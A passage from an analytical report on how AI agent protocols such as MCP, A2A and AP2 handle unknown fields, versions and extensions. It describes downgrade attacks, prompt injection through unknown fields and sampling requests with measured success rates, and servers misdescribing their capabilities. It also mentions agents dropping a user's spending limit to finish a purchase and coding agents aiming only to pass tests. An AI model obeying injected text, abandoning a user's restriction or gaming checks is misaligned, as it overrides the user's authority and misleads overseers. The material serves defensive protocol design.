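For a misspelt field, the best reply seems to be a refusal that names the field and lists the valid ones. An agent that sent `maxSpned` can then find `maxSpend` and try again. But if the seller doesn't support spending limits, the list can't help, and the agent may resend the order without one. The 14 queries with a missing condition suggest that agents would sometimes give up a restriction to complete a purchase, but these experiments don't show how often, because they mostly scored agents on whether they reached the correct call or answer.

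The buyer's harness can prevent this without relying on the model's judgement. If its developer marks the limit as something the agent may not remove, the harness can block any new order that lacks it. When the seller warns that it ignored a field, the harness can look for that field's name in the reply and, if the field was essential, cancel the order or stop the task. This requires the seller to put the name in a fixed field, as the Aries warning does, rather than only in a sentence.

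SilentGuard's main method doesn't apply here directly, because it checks information before the agent uses it. Hiding the receipt for a $260 order would not undo the purchase, so the buyer's harness has to check a quote against the limit before it sends the order. If the quote is too high, the agent can look for another toner seller, but only the person who set the limit should be able to raise it.

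## Do implementations follow the rules they are given?

All five views assume that receivers obey whatever rule the specification sets for unknown elements. But developers can easily get the code for that rule wrong without noticing, because it has no effect until an unknown element arrives.

### Why unused mechanisms stop working

If a protocol allows extensions but nobody publishes one for five years, a program that crashes on any extension will work with all the other software in use during that time. When an extension appears, it crashes some of the programs in use, and the sender appears to be at fault because older competing programs, which don't send the extension, still work.

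Thomson and Pauly explain how this can stop a protocol from changing. Developers are far less likely to adopt a feature that makes their program less reliable than others, even if failures are rare. The alternative is to repair the receivers, which means working out which program is failing, finding its maintainer, agreeing on a fix, contacting the people who run the program and waiting for them to install it.

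Good protocol design doesn't guarantee that implementations will follow the rules. Developers writing the first implementations want basic exchanges to work, and they may postpone version negotiation while there is only one version.

Even a field in regular use can become hard to extend if its values never change. A TLS client names the website it wants in a field that can hold several types of name, but domain names are the only type ever standardised. Programs now handle the field so inconsistently that developers have given up on adding another type. A2A's list of task states could become hard to extend in the same way.

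Simple rules have a better record. Under the first version of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, a program had to discard any message with a different version number and do nothing else. Older programs did this when new versions arrived, and Thomson and Pauly think the clear, simple rule is probably why the new versions spread successfully. This slightly favours refusing unknown versions, which takes one comparison. The AG-UI draft's rule for unrecognised values is more elaborate and gives developers more chances to make mistakes.

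### How a higher version number broke TLS

In TLS 1.2 and earlier, the client announced the highest version it supported, and the server had to choose the highest version both supported. If a client announced 1.3, a server that supported only 1.2 should therefore have replied with 1.2 and continued the connection.

Bugs in servers and in devices along the network path made a significant share of connections fail when clients offered a newer TLS version than the server knew. The rule for handling a higher version number was clear, but TLS 1.2 had been the newest version for ten years when 1.3 came out in 2018, so most servers had rarely received one. The designers of TLS 1.3 abandoned this rule. Clients now leave the original version field at 1.2 and list the versions they support in an extension, which older servers ignore.

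The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project announced in November 2026 that it would publish a new revision every six months, starting on 30 March 2027. If clients send the new version, servers should encounter unknown versions much more often, and a server that mishandles them should fail soon after its developer writes it.

### How a fallback kept DNS servers broken

DNS, the system that looks up the network address for a name like `example.com`, originally had little room for new features. EDNS added a general way to extend it, but some servers failed when they received EDNS queries. Developers of the software that sends queries added a fallback that turned EDNS off for those servers.

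The fallback kept websites reachable but took away most of the pressure to repair the servers. Developers removed the fallback together on a "flag day" in 2019. By then, most DNS software used EDNS and more features depended on it, which made a coordinated change possible. Thomson and Pauly describe the effort as enormous. The few servers that still didn't comply became unreachable for most clients, along with the names they served.

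MCP gateways and clients are now adding a similar fallback. Cloudflare's *MCP server portals support MCP 2026-07-28 specification* (2026) describes a gateway that checks whether a server supports the new revision and uses the 2025 handshake if it doesn't. The fallback is necessary while so many servers are old. But if a server supports both protocols and has a bug in its reply to `server/discover`, the gateway may treat it as old. Everything will appear to work, so the server's operator may never learn of the bug.

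The damage from a few faulty receivers depends on what happens when an extension fails. Multipath TCP lets one connection use several network routes. If a device blocks the extension, the connection continues on one route, so developers can use it wherever it works. TCP Fast Open, which speeds up new connections, needed support almost everywhere, so a very small number of network paths that didn't tolerate it were enough to prevent its deployment. A `preferredCarrier` extension could spread like Multipath TCP, but a buyer can't rely on a spending limit until nearly every seller it might buy from handles the limit correctly.

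### Gaps in MCP's official toolkits

Most MCP developers don't write the protocol code themselves. Model Context Protocol (2026) counted close to half a billion downloads a month across the project's main toolkits, so a check that one toolkit omits will be missing from a great many programs. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPGuard*, looked for such omissions in the official Python and TypeScript toolkits. Their method has three parts:

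1. A program reads MCP's machine-readable schema and compares each constraint with the toolkit's own checks. For example, the schema limits a field called `costPriority` to numbers from 0 to 1, but the Python toolkit checks only that it is a number.
2. Another program collects the rules that appear only in prose, such as "servers must not" do something, and finds the functions that seem relevant. A language model examines them three times, and a suspected omission goes forward if most of its answers agree.
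3. The researchers check each suspected gap against the full code and, where they can, by running it. They sent the Python toolkit a `costPriority` of 1001, and it accepted the value.

The third part was essential. Of the 44 suspected gaps from the schema comparison, 27 were real, compared with only 5 of the 39 from the language model. In one false alarm, a function seemed to accept requests before the handshake had finished, but another layer of the toolkit rejected them.

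| What the toolkit failed to check | Python | TypeScript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The format of web addresses and similar identifiers | 5 | 14 |
| The encoding of binary data | 2 | 0 |
| The range of a number | 3 | 0 |
| That a required field is present | 1 | 2 |
| A condition for carrying out an action | 1 | 1 |
| That the other side declared the capability | 1 | 1 |
| A rule about authorisation | 0 | 1 |
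| Total | 13 | 19 |

Seven gaps occur in both toolkits, so there are 25 distinct gaps. Only one concerns capabilities, and none of the categories covers versions or unknown messages. The capability gap is probably the one Sun and colleagues use as an example, although they are withholding details until the developers fix the problems. An MCP client can declare that it can show the user a form but not send the user to a web page. A server must then not request the web page, but the example code checks only whether the client accepts questions for the user at all.

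This is weak evidence that the toolkits handle unknown elements correctly. Nearly all the gaps concern malformed elements, and the schema comparison didn't examine what happens to extra fields. The researchers also found no relevant code for about 30% of the 485 prose rules, though some of those rules may not be the toolkits' responsibility.

The comparison covered lists of permitted values and confirmed no missing checks there. The toolkits therefore probably reject any value that a later revision adds to such a list. That is conforming behaviour, but an older program would then fail on a new value it could safely have skipped.

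Sun and colleagues then tested 32 public servers from companies such as Adobe, Google and Microsoft. All 32 accepted two badly formed web addresses during the handshake, as expected from the gaps in the TypeScript toolkit. Of the 21 servers that handled requests for data, 15 rejected a malformed identifier, five looked for the data and reported that it didn't exist, and one accepted the identifier. Developers evidently add some checks of their own, mostly where the program acts on the value.

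The researchers finished their tests by 10 July and used the November 2025 revision, so the results don't cover the toolkits' code for the new protocol.

### Official conformance tests

In Sun and colleagues' comparison, both toolkits passed all 42 applicable checks in MCP's official test suite. Neither that suite nor an independent one from Yaw Labs exposed any of the gaps. Both suites mostly send correct messages and check the replies. A test can reveal a missing check in a toolkit only by sending an incorrect message, and a test client built on the same toolkit may block that message.

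Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires a toolkit to pass every applicable test to reach the top tier and 80% of them to reach the second. The Ruby toolkit recently joined the top tier with a perfect score on two revisions of the protocol, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. But no tier requires a toolkit to support extensions, and the score leaves out disputed tests. The score counts compatibility with older revisions only if the toolkit claims to support them. A perfect score is therefore little evidence of how a toolkit behaves in the situations where unknown elements are most likely to appear.

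A newer Model Context Protocol rule, *Conformance tests required for final SEPs*, should help. It requires any change to the protocol's visible behaviour to have a test before it becomes final. The change's sponsors must also list every "must" and "should" in the proposal, with either the check that covers it or the reason there isn't one. One reason for the rule was that two supposedly compliant toolkits sometimes behaved differently. The rule doesn't apply to earlier changes, so older requirements may still have no test.

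GitHub (2026) recommends giving the test suite to a coding agent so the agent can check its own work. This will probably raise scores quickly, but an agent working to pass the tests has no particular reason to handle anything they omit.

Implementations don't always follow explicit requirements. MCP requires servers to sanitise the output of their tools, but *AgentRFC* (2026) found that the reference toolkit doesn't. In other cases, the protocol has no relevant requirement. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) tested whether A2A software limits what one agent may delegate to another, and classed the missing checks as weaknesses in the framework because A2A doesn't require them. JSON-RPC's lack of a rule for unknown fields is a similar weakness, which no conformance test can find.

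### What deployed software supports

Servers adopted the July 2026 revision faster than clients. GitHub's MCP server supported it five days before its release and still works with older clients. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* said client support was still "being rolled out across Claude products".

Zuplo's *MCP compatibility matrix* gives the most detailed picture. It records which revision each of 22 clients and toolkits sends, with a source for every known answer:

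| Revision sent | Clients and toolkits |
| --- | --- |
| July 2026 | 2 |
| November 2025 | 7 |
| June 2025 | 1 |
| Some revision that uses the old handshake | 4 |
| Not published | 8 |

The two clients that send the new revision are a testing tool and the Python toolkit, so no everyday application in the table is known to use it. Version 2.0.0 of the TypeScript toolkit appears under November 2025, which fits its default of performing the old handshake. Zuplo, which sells a gateway for this kind of mismatch, last checked its oldest entries on 31 July, three days after the release, so some clients have probably updated since then.

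If clients rarely send the new revision, they rarely test how servers respond to it. The error for unsupported versions could then stay almost unused, which is how the TLS problem began.

#### Features and declarations

Support for individual features is also uneven. In *Example Clients*, a community-maintained list for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the first 16 clients all supported tools, but six listed no other feature. Only one listed elicitation, which lets a server send the user a question. A seller would often have been unable to ask the user through MCP what a spending limit covers.

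Declared capabilities do not always give servers enough information. Apify built *MCP Client Capabilities*, a separate database of what each client supports, because its developers found the declarations in the old handshake "not sufficient". According to Model Context Protocol's *Support for MCP client features*, every client in the Go toolkit has the capability to announce changes to its list of folders. A server that sees this capability therefore cannot tell whether the application has any folders to list.

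Extension declarations can be misleading too. Model Context Protocol's *Client matrix* warns that most clients with the Events extension follow a draft rather than the final version. Two programs could both declare Events and still expect different messages.

#### Live servers and unknown methods

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026, before the new revision came out. One test sent faulty messages, including calls to unknown methods, and flagged 52 servers (13%) for replying with internal details, such as a stack trace, instead of a standard error.

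The test also included messages with a wrong JSON-RPC version or a missing `id`, and Padilla doesn't report these separately, so the share of servers that mishandled unknown methods in this way may be lower. But the test may have missed servers that ignored the unknown method and reported success.

Padilla also found that 193 of 464 servers became unreachable within three days. This would make an EDNS-style flag day difficult to organise, since many operators would be gone before anyone contacted them. Long-lived servers that nobody maintains are a bigger problem, because their bugs stay online with them. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that developers had updated only 40.9% of 8,060 servers in the previous 90 days.

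### Sending meaningless values on purpose

TLS developers found a way to test software already in use. GREASE, short for "Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility", reserves a set of values that will never have a meaning. A client that uses it picks from these at random, usually just one, and adds its pick to the options it offers. A correct server ignores the value and chooses a real option, but a faulty one fails straight away, so its developer can repair it before anyone depends on a real new value.

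A developer could cheat by writing code that recognises and removes the reserved values. GREASE relies on this taking at least as much work as following the rule. Reserving random or unevenly spaced values may further discourage such filtering.

Thomson and Pauly report that GREASE has exposed faults in TLS software, but they don't consider it proven for protocols in general. It tests whether a receiver tolerates a new value, which is only a small part of supporting a real extension. It also works only if enough participants accept that some of their connections will fail.

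GREASE can't test the old TLS version rule, under which announcing one version implies support for all lower ones. If a client that supports only 1.2 announced an invented version 1.9, a server might reasonably choose 1.3, which the client doesn't support.

#### Would this work for agents?

Thomson and Pauly wrote before MCP and A2A existed, so the case for using GREASE with agents is based on reasoning rather than experiments. The case seems strongest where only ordinary software, not a model, reads the GREASE value. An MCP client could add a meaningless entry, such as `com.example/grease-4f1a`, to the extensions it declares in each request. The MCP project would need to reserve such names, and a correct server would skip the entry without showing it to a model.

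Version handling would be easier to test in MCP than in TLS, because each MCP version string refers to a single version. A client could call `server/discover` with a made-up date as its version, and a correct server would return the error that lists the versions it supports.

Testing whether an agent checks must-understand flags requires a request that it should reject. A buyer could do this without purchasing anything by asking for a quote and marking an invented extension as essential. A seller that returned a price would show that it doesn't check the flag.

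Dummy values work less well in anything a model reads, such as the skills in an Agent Card or the description of a tool. A made-up extension called `priority-refunds` might lead a buyer's model to choose the seller that lists it. If models send queries about unfamiliar entries, each dummy value would also trigger a pointless exchange.

An obviously meaningless name would avoid both problems, but it would make a poor test because a model trained on text about GREASE could recognise and skip `grease-4f1a`, yet still guess at the meaning of `spending-limit`. Developers would learn more by giving the model realistic unknown extensions in a simulation, where a wrong guess does no harm. In live traffic, the receiver's harness should remove dummy values before the model sees them.

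When a test fails, the sender's harness should report the failure to its own developer and, where possible, to whoever runs the receiver. If it retries without the dummy value and reports nothing, the request succeeds and the faulty receiver stays in use, as happened with EDNS.

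## What ignoring and refusing do to safety and security

The spending limit in the toner order is a made-up example, but developers have designed real safeguards as extensions to A2A and MCP. A receiver that doesn't know these extensions may skip them, as it may any other extension. The evidence on what happens when a safeguard is skipped comes mostly from laboratory tests and analyses of the specifications, because the safeguards are too new to have a record of incidents.

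### A purchase mandate that the seller ignores

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced by Google, lets an agent prove that a user authorised a purchase by presenting a mandate, a signed record of what the user agreed to. The protocol's *A2A Extension for AP2* describes how version 0.1 carries mandates inside A2A messages. Its sample purchase request has fields for the permitted merchants, the product codes and an expiry date, but none for a maximum price, so a $200 limit would have to go in the plain-language description.

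Version 0.2, released in April 2026, can put the limit in a field. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, explain how it works when the user is away. Applied to the toner order, the steps are:

1. The user approves "open" mandates that allow a purchase of up to $200 and name the buying agent's key.
2. The seller signs a checkout for ten cartridges at $260.
3. The buying agent looks for open mandates that cover this checkout. If it has them, it signs "closed" mandates for exactly that purchase.
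4. A credential provider, which issues payment tokens, checks the payment mandates against the user's limit before it releases one. The seller separately checks the checkout mandates.

The $260 purchase should fail at step 3. If the buying agent makes a mistake there, it should fail at step 4.

Ignoring a safeguard does much less harm when another party enforces it independently. A seller that doesn't know AP2 may skip the mandate and treat the message as an ordinary order. If the seller needs a token from the credential provider to get paid, it can't collect the money without a valid mandate, so the limit still holds. If the buyer has an account with the seller and pays by invoice, nobody checks the mandate and the order goes through at $260.

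Merchants should set A2A's `required` field for AP2, so that a client without the extension gets an error instead of completing a purchase. This works only if the merchant's software refuses the request. Aviv and colleagues describe a threat in which the software continues without AP2's checks after an extension mismatch. They rated it among the eight most serious of 48 threats and demonstrated all eight on a testbed, which they built because no complete public AP2 deployment was available.

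A restriction can also disappear before anyone signs. In one demonstration, a tool's reply didn't name a payee, so the software that turned the reply into a mandate included no restriction on who could receive the money. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen clearly show when such a restriction is missing and block signing unless the user has explicitly accepted its absence.

### Terms of use that the caller ignores

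*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes an extension for terms of use. A data analysis agent might forbid its callers to keep the results or use them to profile individuals. Ordinary login systems control who may call the agent, but not what callers may do with the results.

Under Anumati, the service publishes its terms as separate clauses, each of which in effect carries a must-understand flag. The calling agent must respond to every clause, recording whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it. The service then blocks any skill governed by a clause that the caller disputes or didn't understand, and leaves the other skills available. Before each call, the caller also records which clause it considered and why it decided the call was allowed.

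A caller that doesn't recognise the service's version of Anumati should fall back to the highest version both sides support, or decline. Kadaboina gives no test for choosing between the two. Declining is safer if the newer version added a protection that the service relies on.

A service has two ways to stop a caller that ignores the extension completely. It can mark the extension as required in A2A, and it can use Anumati's middleware, a program placed in front of the agent, to refuse any call without a consent record. Kadaboina checked the middleware's rule with a formal model and found no way to bypass it, within limits such as a maximum of three changes to the terms. The check can't establish whether an operator has installed the middleware. If it isn't installed, a caller could receive the data and never see the terms.

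The protection is weaker in MCP. There, Anumati adds a `usagePolicy` entry to the server's capabilities, and the entry contains the line `"acceptanceRequired": true`. A client that doesn't know `usagePolicy` skips the whole entry, including the line that makes acceptance compulsory, so everything depends on the server refusing the call. (The design also uses the opening handshake that MCP removed in July 2026, so the entry would need to move to `server/discover`.)

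Even a complete consent record doesn't prove that the caller complied. Kadaboina acknowledges that a dishonest agent could accept a prohibition and then break it, but argues that the record would at least make the bad faith easier to prove.

### What MCP and A2A cannot express

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) checked protocols for six functions that a group of agents would need to make decisions under agreed rules: membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to a person, and an audit trail. A protocol scored two points for each function it fully supported and one for each it partially supported.

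MCP and A2A each scored 1 out of 12. MCP's point was for a partial audit trail, and A2A's was for Agent Cards, which work a little like a membership list. None of the five protocols in the study supported voting, dissent or escalation, even partially.

The low scores partly reflect the choice of functions. MCP connects applications to tools, and a tool such as a calendar doesn't need voting. Kang and Diponegoro also gave MCP no credit for elicitation, which lets a server ask a person for input, because it has no rule about which decisions must go to a person. They scored the November 2025 revision. MCP's one point rested partly on sessions, which the July 2026 revision removed.

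Gaps in the core protocol still matter for unknown elements, because anything the protocol lacks must be sent as an extension or as free text. Suppose three agents review a software change and one objects that it leaves customer data unencrypted. If the objection is in an extension field that the agent collecting the reviews doesn't recognize, its summary may list two approvals and no objection, which gives the manager reading it no reason to look further.

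Kang and Diponegoro think A2A extensions could fill the gaps, but report that nobody had proposed one. Anumati comes close, because its repository includes a separate proposal for referring decisions to a governance agent.

### Forced downgrade

Falling back to an older version is reasonable when the other side supports nothing newer. In a downgrade attack, someone who can interfere with the connection makes a newer, safer version appear unsupported, so the two sides settle on a weaker one. In 2014, Google researchers showed that an attack called POODLE could push web browsers into using SSL 3.0, an obsolete predecessor of TLS. Browsers at the time retried failed connections with older versions, so an attacker only had to make the attempts with newer versions fail.

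TLS 1.3 lets a client detect a forced downgrade to an older version. Every TLS server sends a random number at the start of a connection. If a server supports 1.3 but receives a request for 1.2, it must replace the last eight bytes of that number with a fixed marker. A client that supports 1.3 checks for the marker whenever it ends up on an older version. The marker means that both sides support 1.3 and something has interfered, so the client must close the connection. An attacker can't erase the marker without being detected, because with the usual TLS 1.2 key exchanges the server signs the random number.

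The marker doesn't break older software. A server that predates TLS 1.3 sends ordinary random bytes, so new clients can still connect to it, and an old client that receives the marker sees only a random number. The scheme relies on old clients ignoring the marker and new clients refusing to continue when they see it.

#### Is there an equivalent for agents?

Model Context Protocol's compatibility rules contain nothing similar. A client that supports both the old and new protocols falls back to the old one after any error it doesn't recognise. A server that also supports both then answers the old handshake without indicating that it could have used the new protocol. Clients should remember which kind of server they found, but they check again if the remembered answer later fails, so somebody who could cause a failure could also cause a new check.

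The official TypeScript toolkit leaves less room for this. According to the Model Context Protocol's guide, the toolkit's automatic mode doesn't fall back to an older revision after a login refusal or a server crash. Web browsers are an exception, because their security rules may block the check and hide the reason. The client then falls back, since many old servers don't permit the new headers. A developer can prevent fallback by pinning the new revision or by removing every old one from the client's list of supported versions.

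A malicious server can present itself as old without interfering with anyone's traffic, and a client that supports both protocols will follow the older rules with it. A marker like the one in TLS wouldn't help, because the malicious server wouldn't send it. The client would have to refuse old servers or remember what this server supported before. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes the second approach for an MCP security extension. Once a server has presented valid security credentials, the client expects them on every later connection and warns the user if they are missing, but this can't protect the first connection.

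A2A has part of what it would need to detect a downgrade to an older version. An agent can sign its Agent Card, so a client could flag a mismatch if the signed card listed version 1.0 but the agent then reported that it didn't support that version. But *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) notes that signing is optional. The card's signature also doesn't cover the version header on each request. If a gateway removed that header, an agent that supports both 1.0 and 0.3 would read the request as version 0.3.

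Encryption prevents outsiders from making such changes, so the attacker would normally need to control a gateway or one of the two ends. For the core versions of MCP and A2A, the concern is based on the rules, not on known attacks. But in AP2, agents that fell back from version 0.2 to 0.1 would lose defences against replay, in which somebody reuses an old authorisation.

### Who checks what a party declares?

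In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot criticized MCP based on a December 2024 revision. In that revision, servers described their own capabilities and nobody verified the descriptions. The specification also didn't require clients to check each later message against what the server had declared.

Their main example is sampling, a feature with which a server asks the client's language model to write something. A server that had declared only that it offered documents could still send a sampling request, and the model might receive the server's text as if the user had written it. (In MCP the client declares sampling, not the server, so the example isn't quite right. But a client that offered sampling to all its servers would have had the same problem.)

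One study tested 847 attack scenarios on three models that are now old. The attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time through MCP and 26.4% of the time when the same tools were connected directly. Attacks that used sampling succeeded 67.2% of the time.

The July 2026 revision addressed much of this, as its changelog shows (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server can no longer send the client unprompted requests. If it needs more input, it must indicate this in its reply to a request from the client, which then decides whether to retry with the answer. The project has also deprecated sampling, which will remain available for at least a year.

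The TypeScript toolkit enforces these rules. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains that a client on a new-style connection discards any request the server starts. On the server side, the toolkit refuses to ask for anything that needs a capability the client didn't declare. Old-style connections, which are still the toolkit's default, keep the old behaviour.

The new revision enforces declarations better but doesn't make them more truthful. Liu (2026) notes in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* that the name a client gives for its software is a description, not an authenticated identity. A server shouldn't relax a check because a client says it is a well-known product.

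A2A has the same weakness. Lotfi and colleagues explain that agents describe their own skills, and that a signed card proves who published the claims but not that they are true. An agent could follow every rule in the specification, advertise a skill it doesn't have, and receive confidential data from clients that believed it. The researchers found this by using language models to map the specification's possible states and search the map for weaknesses. Expert reviewers confirmed 11 of the 15 distinct candidate weaknesses. These are flaws in the written rules, and the study doesn't show that anyone has exploited them.

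Lotfi and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties vouch for sensitive skills, possibly through an A2A extension. Clients that don't recognize the extension would ignore it and accept the agent card as before.

### When unknown text reaches a model

An ordinary program that skips a field does nothing with its contents. But a language model receives its user's instructions and other people's data as one stream of text, and can't always distinguish the two. A sentence in an unknown field can therefore change what the model does even though no code implements the field, which is a form of prompt injection. Aviv and colleagues warn that models are especially likely to treat tool descriptions as instructions.

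Alexander's proposal for MCP extensions, SEP-2133, advises clients and servers to treat any data that an extension introduces as untrusted and to validate it thoroughly. A seller that knows the spending-limit extension can check that the limit is a number and that the currency is on a list, but one that doesn't has no rules to check the data against.

That seller's harness could withhold the extension's contents from the model and tell it only that the request included an unsupported extension. The model could then ask the buyer whether to continue.

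Instructing the model to be careful helps only a little. When Maloyan and Namiot told models never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, the success rate of attacks that crossed from one server to another fell from 61.3% to 47.2%.

Liu tested a stronger approach, in which no text can give an agent permission to do anything. Before each action, ordinary code checks it against a list of permissions that outside content can't change. Two separately built versions of this check blocked all 18 scripted violations and allowed all 25 legitimate tasks. Liu designed both the checks and those cases, so the perfect score is not very surprising. A better test used 24 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark, with a live model. Without the checks, the attacker reached its goal four times. With them, both versions blocked every call the attacker wanted.

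If each action is checked for authorisation, a malicious field might still cause a seller's model to attempt a refund, but an unauthorised refund would fail. But if an agent is allowed to read a confidential file and send messages to a partner, checking each action separately won't stop it from copying the file into a message.

### Gateways that strip or reject extensions

A gateway between two agents applies its own rules to unknown extensions, and the agents may not know the result. Affinidi's gateway, for example, lets unlisted extensions through unless its operator sets it to strip or reject them, and it can apply different rules to requests and replies.

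Stripping extensions at a gateway can improve security because it keeps unreviewed text away from the agent behind the gateway. But it can also remove safeguards, such as a buyer's spending limit, before the message reaches the seller. If the gateway also stripped extension data from replies, the buyer might not receive the list of activated extensions, which would have been its best chance of noticing that the limit was gone. If the gateway rejected the message instead, the sender would at least know that something went wrong, so an operator should probably reserve silent stripping for extensions that it knows are safe to remove.

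Signatures solve only part of this problem. A gateway can't raise the limit in a signed AP2 mandate from $200 to $300 without invalidating the signature, but it can remove the mandate altogether. A party beyond the gateway therefore has to require a mandate, as AP2's credential provider does.

### What refusal costs

The best-documented incidents in this area came from refusing too much. In 2023 and 2025, routers that closed their connections over one faulty attribute cut off networks that were not at fault. An attacker who can add an unknown element to a message, or remove a required one, could similarly make a strict agent refuse a legitimate request. Aviv and colleagues list blocking authorised payments as one of six goals an attacker might have.

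Refusing a toner order because of an unrecognised field does little damage, but refusing a command to shut down a pump during a leak could be far worse than ignoring the field.

Asking can also cause delays. Lotfi and colleagues point out that A2A sets no time limit on a task waiting for input, so the task can stay open indefinitely if the client never answers.

Refusal also blocks harmless requests. An MCP client that knows only the old handshake can't use a server that has dropped it. Under one Anumati setting, a new version of the terms cancels the caller's consent and blocks every skill until the caller has reviewed the changes, which could stop a long task halfway through. Kadaboina suggests a grace period for tasks already under way but leaves the details open. Each clause of the terms keeps a stable identifier, so a service could also limit the block to skills whose clauses had changed.

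#### Pressure to switch checks off

People tend to disable a check that gets in the way of their work. Maloyan and Namiot measured how much work is at stake when a client restricts the flow of data between MCP servers:

| Data passing between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always allowed | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

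The strict setting prevents most of the attacks but loses about a third of the tasks that would otherwise succeed. If one task in 1,000 involves an attack, then over 1,000 tasks it would prevent about half a successful attack on average and lose about 324 tasks. It would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did more than about 600 times as much harm as a completed task does good. That may be true for an agent that handles large payments, but few people would accept the trade for routine office work.

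Asking the user halves the attacks and loses far fewer tasks, but it protects only users who read the question. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes alert fatigue, in which people approve agents' requests without reviewing them properly. Kadaboina saw something similar while running a terms-of-service system at a consumer technology company, where the median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen.

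Narrower refusals may give operators less reason to turn a check off. In one of Liu's experiments, a control that limited what an agent could do after reading confidential data stopped leaks only by refusing unrelated work as well. A second control, which gave the agent a reference to the data instead of the text, blocked the leaks it was tested on and let the unrelated work continue. A strict seller could similarly refuse orders that use an unknown extension but still answer questions about prices and stock.
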